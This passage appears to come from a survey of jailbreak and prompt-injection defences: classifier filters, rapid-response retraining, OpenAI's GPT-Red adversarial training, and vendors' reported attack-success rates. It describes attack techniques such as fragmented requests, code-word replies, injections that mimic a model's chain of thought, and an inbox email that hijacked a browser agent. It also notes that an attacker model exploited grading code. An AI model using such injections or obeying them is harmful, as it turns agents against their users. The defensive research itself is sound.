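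### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in separate input and output filters. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request across harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble them, or have the model answer in code words that look innocent without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt.

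Such disguises can also make the model less capable. On GPQA, two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive poor answers, but the difference between the two suggests that other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output filter, and the new system cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce this cost, the researchers put a small filter in front of a larger one. The small filter reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one, which makes the decision. The small filter can have a high false alarm rate because a false alarm only uses some extra computation.

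The final system replaces the small filter with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the main model already computes as it reads and writes. If $\psi_k$ is the list of these numbers at token $k$, the probe's score is $w \cdot \psi_k + c$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight, which works well because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes.

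People tested four systems by trying to get eight forbidden questions answered. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is a single attack that got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The table shows the filters' compute relative to the old pair, and refusals as a share of ordinary traffic.

| System | Cost of filters | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals |
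|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The evidence that the final system is harder to attack is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities that the difference could be due to chance. At the old filters' rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps.

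Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The 0.073% in the table is a fairer baseline, and it makes the improvement modest. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.05% would still block about five harmless requests for each attack it caught.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Paid testers also found none for the system with two filters, but experts outside the bounty programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The result for the final system may therefore depend on who tested it.

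### Rapid Response

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training can be months behind the newest jailbreaks. A filter is smaller, and replacing it doesn't change the main model's other abilities, so the developer has less to retest. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore the previous filter.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter could adapt after seeing only one successful attack from each of six strategies. A language model summarised how each attack worked, then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate it for other harmful goals. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter input filter on these imitations and on harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

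The retrained filter reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three protected models. It reduced the success rate of "out-of-distribution" attacks, the paper's term for unseen variants of the same strategies, by a factor of more than 15. For example, the filter was trained on requests written in one set of codes and then tested on requests in Morse code. The experiment didn't test any strategy that was missing entirely from the filter's training data.

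The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the six observed attacks, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Filters made of text-matching rules also worked well on the original strategies, but their performance dropped much more on the variants.

The retrained filter refused harmless requests only slightly more often than the original filter. Peng and colleagues set its threshold to match the original's refusal rate, but they measured refusals on WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples. The low refusal rate may partly result from training on similar requests.

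Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. It suits rules where one violation does little harm or an attacker needs many answers to do serious damage, but it is much less suitable where a single answer could be disastrous.

### Updating filters over time

Later studies tested filters over longer periods. Piet and colleagues trained one on jailbreaks from one month of 2023, and the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. When they retrained a filter every week on labels it had generated itself, it missed 0.3% of attacks at a 0.1% false alarm rate, compared with about 4% without retraining. Retraining on human labels worked no better.

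This success depended on the jailbreaks changing slowly. Most of the attacks came from 76 templates on one website, and nobody was trying to evade this particular filter. A filter that labels its own training data will also reinforce its mistakes if it doesn't recognise a new strategy.

To catch new attack strategies, Piet and colleagues added a monitor to find prompts that drew a harmful reply. It keeps the disguise around the harmful request, replaces the request with ten others, and checks whether the disguise still works. The monitor found some token-search attacks that the filter had missed. But it had a false alarm rate of about 1%, so it is better suited to alerting analysts than to blocking users.

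*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that adapted quickly to most new jailbreaks, with a median of two training updates, and retained what it had learned before. It took longer to adapt to requests in Zulu or encoded text. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead searches for new jailbreak material on a schedule, such as weekly, and adds it to its filter's knowledge bases.

The most detailed evidence comes from the security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with 1.7 billion parameters that the company has updated with generated examples since April 2026. After staff confirm a new threat, language models generate about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. It then trains a new filter on these and the data from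 all earlier rounds.

The table shows F1 scores on real traffic for five threats, in the order Sangfor trained on them. The early work on offensive messages also used F1, and higher is better.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before training on this threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
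| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Harmful requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training the filters on other threats helped only a little against a given threat, while training on that threat nearly solved the problem. The comparison probably understates how well the filters generalise, because Sangfor picked threats that had got past the filter in use. The filters also improved on versions of the jailbreaks that other researchers had published. On one that uses mathematical symbols, the score rose from 77.3 to 92.4 after the final round.

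The updates also reduced false alarms. The original filter blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests, and the version trained on role-play blocked 1.7%. A rate of 1.7% is still too high for ordinary traffic, but these test requests were much closer to harmful ones than most requests are.

A typical update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. In about two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little available training data, and people had to take over. Ming and colleagues attribute the failures to the models that generate the examples, which write poorly in such languages.

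## Results from deployed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train released models to resist attacks, and usually use filters as well. Their reports cover much more capable models than most of the experiments described so far. But they mostly compare a new release with an older one, and the two differ in many ways besides the attacks in their training data.

OpenAI has published the most detail, mainly about GPT-Red, the attacker model whose attacks it used to train GPT-5.6 in 2026.

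### GPT-Red's training scenarios

OpenAI already had large collections of tasks for teaching its models ordinary work, such as searching the web or editing code. Wallace and colleagues turned these into attack scenarios. They paused the defender partway through a task and let GPT-Red change something the defender was about to read, such as an email, a search result, a local file or a photographed receipt. Each scenario had an attack goal, such as making the defender send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

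GPT-Red could edit only one tool response or a few unprotected files. It saw the user's latest message and the text it would change, and could try a limited number of attacks on the defender before submitting one. After a trial, it sometimes saw everything the defender had done, and often saw each token's probability. Most outside attackers would have less information. Programs and judge models checked that each attack stayed within the scenario's limits, and invalid attacks received no reward.

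Other scenarios covered what OpenAI calls direct prompt injection, where the attack is usually in the user's own message. Code graded many of these scenarios. A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks for harmful content, where a judge scored each answer by how close it came to the most harmful answer possible.

The attackers also learned to exploit the grading code. In one scenario, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker wrote in Chinese and asked for a reply in Chinese, and the code counted the Chinese reply as a violation. Training against this attack could teach a model to avoid Chinese without making it better at following rules. OpenAI used a collection of such edge cases as one of its benchmarks for GPT-5.6, so some of the improvement on that benchmark may come from learning the grading code's quirks.

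### Self-play against several defenders

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published run devoted to safety. It trained against many defenders, including OpenAI's most robust earlier models, because attackers trained against a single defender in preliminary runs had often settled on a few similar strategies. In another early run, with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, apparently because the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

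Wallace and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. They trained it against three attackers: a prompted model that never learned, a similar model that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that learned through self-play. On held-out direct injections, the defender improved fastest and became most robust when trained against the self-play attacker.

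This comparison is the paper's best evidence that a better attacker produces better training, since the three versions had the same starting model but different attackers. But it covered only direct injections. Because all three versions trained on attacks, it also doesn't show what the same amount of other training would have done.

### GPT-Red and human attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on recreated scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

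Part of that gap comes from being able to test attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and much better when it could try attacks and revise them. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

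GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Separately, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

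These results are about the attacker, GPT-Red. They make its failures against a retrained model more informative, but they don't show that training on its attacks makes another model safer.

### The training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI generated prompt injections with GPT-Red and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. It used three methods to hold out some attacks for testing. It ranked a set of attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It held out one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search. It also held out all of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and tools on a software project.

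GPT-5.6's success rate as defender rose above 50% on all of these held-out tests, with a high of 89%. Errors in the test labels account for some of the failures. The tests used tasks or wording that were new to GPT-5.6, but the attacks came from the attacker it had trained against.

Two further tests used the competition's scenarios. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks on GPT-5.6 and could adapt them to its responses, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a percentage of scenarios rather than attempts. After OpenAI corrected one grading error, the results showed that none of the human attacks from the competition worked on GPT-5.6. These attackers were new to the model, but they had written their attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them.

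The announcement by Wallace and colleagues highlights three other results:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark as its best released model from four months earlier.
- Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it.
- The success rate of one class of attack fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10%.

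The first figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't name the older model or give the two failure rates. A sixfold reduction could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The older model had probably also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, which OpenAI had used in every release since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. If so, the figure compares training on a stronger attacker's data with training on a weaker one's, rather than with training on no such data.

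The 0.05% success rate was measured on held-out scenarios but with the same attacker, GPT-Red, which had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. In the AdvPrompter experiment, an attacker regained much of its success after training further against the retrained model. OpenAI reports no such test of GPT-Red on GPT-5.6. The 0.05% also covers only direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a success rate of 3.77% per attempt, about 75 times as high, for indirect injections, which are hidden in material an agent reads.

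The third result concerns a strategy that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. The attacker writes text that looks like the target's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the target acts on the text as if it were its own reasoning. In the paper's version of the test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 had very probably trained on examples of this strategy, because GPT-Red often uses it. The result is good evidence that a developer can largely fix a known weakness, but not that the model will resist new strategies.

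OpenAI says it tested general abilities and overrefusal thoroughly and found normal capabilities unaffected, but the announcement contains no figures for either.

#### Jailbreaks

The improvement did not extend to every kind of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's system card (a document on its safety tests), describes a test in which attackers adapt their jailbreaks over several messages. The versions of GPT-5.6 released that month did about as well as recent predecessors. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on conversations of several messages, so one would expect the least benefit here.

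The update also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on OpenAI's older test of injections in connected apps. Earlier models had already scored 99.8% or more, so the test was too easy to show much further progress.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.6

Gray Swan, a security company, runs competitions in which people attack AI agents, and tests models on attacks collected there. Anthropic published Gray Swan's results for several companies' models in the system card for Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them. The table lists these results alongside OpenAI's own figures for indirect injections, all as percentages.

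| Model | OpenAI's tests, success per attempt | Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94 | 43.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5 against Gray Swan's attacks, even though GPT-Red had found working attacks on GPT-5.5 and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red. This suggests that the latest round of training added little protection against attacks from other sources. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training as a whole, because GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

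The three versions of GPT-5.6 also rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Luna did best on OpenAI's attacks and worst on Gray Swan's. This may be because Luna learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks without learning a more general skill, but the tests also differ in their tasks and in how they count successes.

In Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 38%, so the successes were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios.

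Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI and chose to publish these figures, though Gray Swan designed the test.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI continued adversarial training with GPT-Red and that the share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share reached 99.99% for direct injections, so OpenAI's tests have little room left to measure further improvement.

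This time, results on Gray Swan's test also improved. On 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card gives 20.0% for Sol, probably because the two cards used different sets of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% shouldn't be compared with the Claude results.

Attack success fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's tests, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's rates are counted over 15 attempts, which explains little of this difference. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, those rates would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold reduction. The outside test supports the claim that Astra is more robust, but the improvement it found is much smaller.

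Some of that improvement may not come from training, because OpenAI gave Gray Swan a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from two kinds of unseen attacker. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had produced no training data. A second test used attackers that adapt over several messages and were, according to OpenAI, quite different from those in training. Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. These are stronger tests of generalisation than using held-out attacks from an attacker that also produced training data. Astra did better than earlier models on both.

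The fixed tests have a bias that also affects the GPT-5.6 results. Attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier OpenAI models, so those models were bound to do badly, and a model with different weaknesses would probably do better even without adversarial training. The adaptive attackers avoid much of this problem because they respond to the model they are attacking.

OpenAI also reported that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones, so the extra robustness did not come from refusing more overall.

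### Google's work on Gemini

Google's Gemini models can use tools to access a user's data, and some of those tools also expose the models to untrusted text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that malicious instructions placed in that text, called prompt injections, can make Gemini mishandle the user's data or permissions.

According to daily.dev's summary of Google's work on Gemini in Workspace, Google expands newly discovered attacks into synthetic training data, and a tool called Simula increased data generation by 75%. That figure does not measure how much harder Gemini has become to attack. Google uses the data to retrain its classifiers, and it also trains Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company can't solve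 prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

### Browser agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

An agent that uses a web browser can encounter an injection on any page and can do most things its user can, so both companies have put particular effort into protecting these agents.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in Atlas, the company's browser. The attacker could test a draft in a simulator, see the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times. Some of its attacks took tens or hundreds of steps. In one attack, an email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the resignation letter instead.

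OpenAI trained its Atlas agent on generated attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025. The automated attacker had found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, and it strengthened other safeguards at the same time, so its report doesn't show how well the training worked.

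Anthropic published figures for its own browser agent a month earlier. The company embeds injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognising and disobeying them. It then tested four models with an attacker that combines techniques known to work and adapts over 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered.

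| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

These results are more useful than a single figure for the whole product because Anthropic reported the effects of the model and the safeguards separately. Opus 4.5 was more robust than the other models, but the improved safeguards made a bigger difference than the choice of model. With those safeguards, even the older Sonnet 4 was nearly as well protected as Opus 4.5. Anthropic's figures don't include how often the agent stopped working on harmless pages.

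In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

### How the test changes the rate

Anthropic has since replaced its browser test because no attack in the old one worked on its newest models. It also trains Claude on a growing library of attacks from its automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a new test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Without additional safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Opus 5.

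With the best safeguards available in November 2025, the rate for Opus 4.5 was still 16.7%, compared with 1.4% on the earlier test. Anthropic had changed the grading and the model's reasoning settings as well as the attacks, but the model was the same and the rate was about twelve times as high.

Anthropic adds any attack that works on a current model to the training library. It doesn't say whether it excludes attacks from the new test. If some of them entered the library, Opus 5's improvement would partly reflect training on the test.

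Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, has at least five published success rates:

| Test of Opus 4.8 | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Known techniques, browser agent in its current configuration | Under 0.08% |
| 129 browser environments, with safeguards, per attempt | 0.5% |
| The same environments, without safeguards, per attempt | 31.5% |
| Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% |

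The first figure is from Anthropic, the next two from the system card as reported by VentureBeat, and the last two from the results quoted by Schneier on Security. The model was not trained on the 129 environments. All of these figures are correct, but the first alone would give a reader a very different impression of the model than the third alone.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the later Opus 5 succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios and had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate in such scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. The headline's "solved" goes too far, because 3.8% of attacks succeeded on Anthropic's newer test before safeguards were applied.

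### Attributing the improvement

Suppose an older release has violation rate $v_{\text{old}}$ on some test. The new release, trained with generated attacks, has rate $v_{\text{with}}$, and the same new model trained without them would have had rate $v_{\text{without}}$. The published improvement is then the sum of two parts:

$$v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{with}} = (v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{without}}) + (v_{\text{without}} - v_{\text{with}}).$$

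To measure the effect of training on the generated attacks, a developer has to train a version of the new model without them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports results for such a version of any release described here.

Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning succeeded 94.8% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 4.1% on GPT-5.6, a fall of 90.7 percentage points. Training on GPT-Red's attacks probably helped, since the fall is so large and the strategy so specific, but the size of its effect can't be determined from these two rates. GPT-Red's data would account for about 76 points of the fall if GPT-5.6 would have failed 80% of the time without it, but only about 26 if it would have failed 30% of the time.

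Other changes between releases could also affect robustness. OpenAI lists alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra that range from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Differences between models from the same company also suggest that something besides attack data may matter. VentureBeat reports that in the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos Preview was trained on more attacks or is simply better at distinguishing a web page's instructions from its user's.

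The companies also don't report how much adversarial data they used or how much weight they gave it. OpenAI compares the computation used to train GPT-Red with the computation used for its other models, but doesn't give the number of attacks in GPT-5.6's training or the share of that training they made up. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its library, and Google doesn't publish the starting point for its 75% increase. Other developers therefore can't tell from these reports how many attacks to add, or whether fewer would have worked as well.

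Training a large model twice would be expensive, but a developer could run the comparison on a smaller model or on only the final stage of training. OpenAI's controlled experiment with three attackers was close to this. Adding a fourth version, trained for the same time on ordinary tasks without attacks, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the attacks. Testing all four versions on Gray Swan's attacks and on harmless tasks would have shown whether the improvement carried over to other attackers and how much usefulness the models lost.
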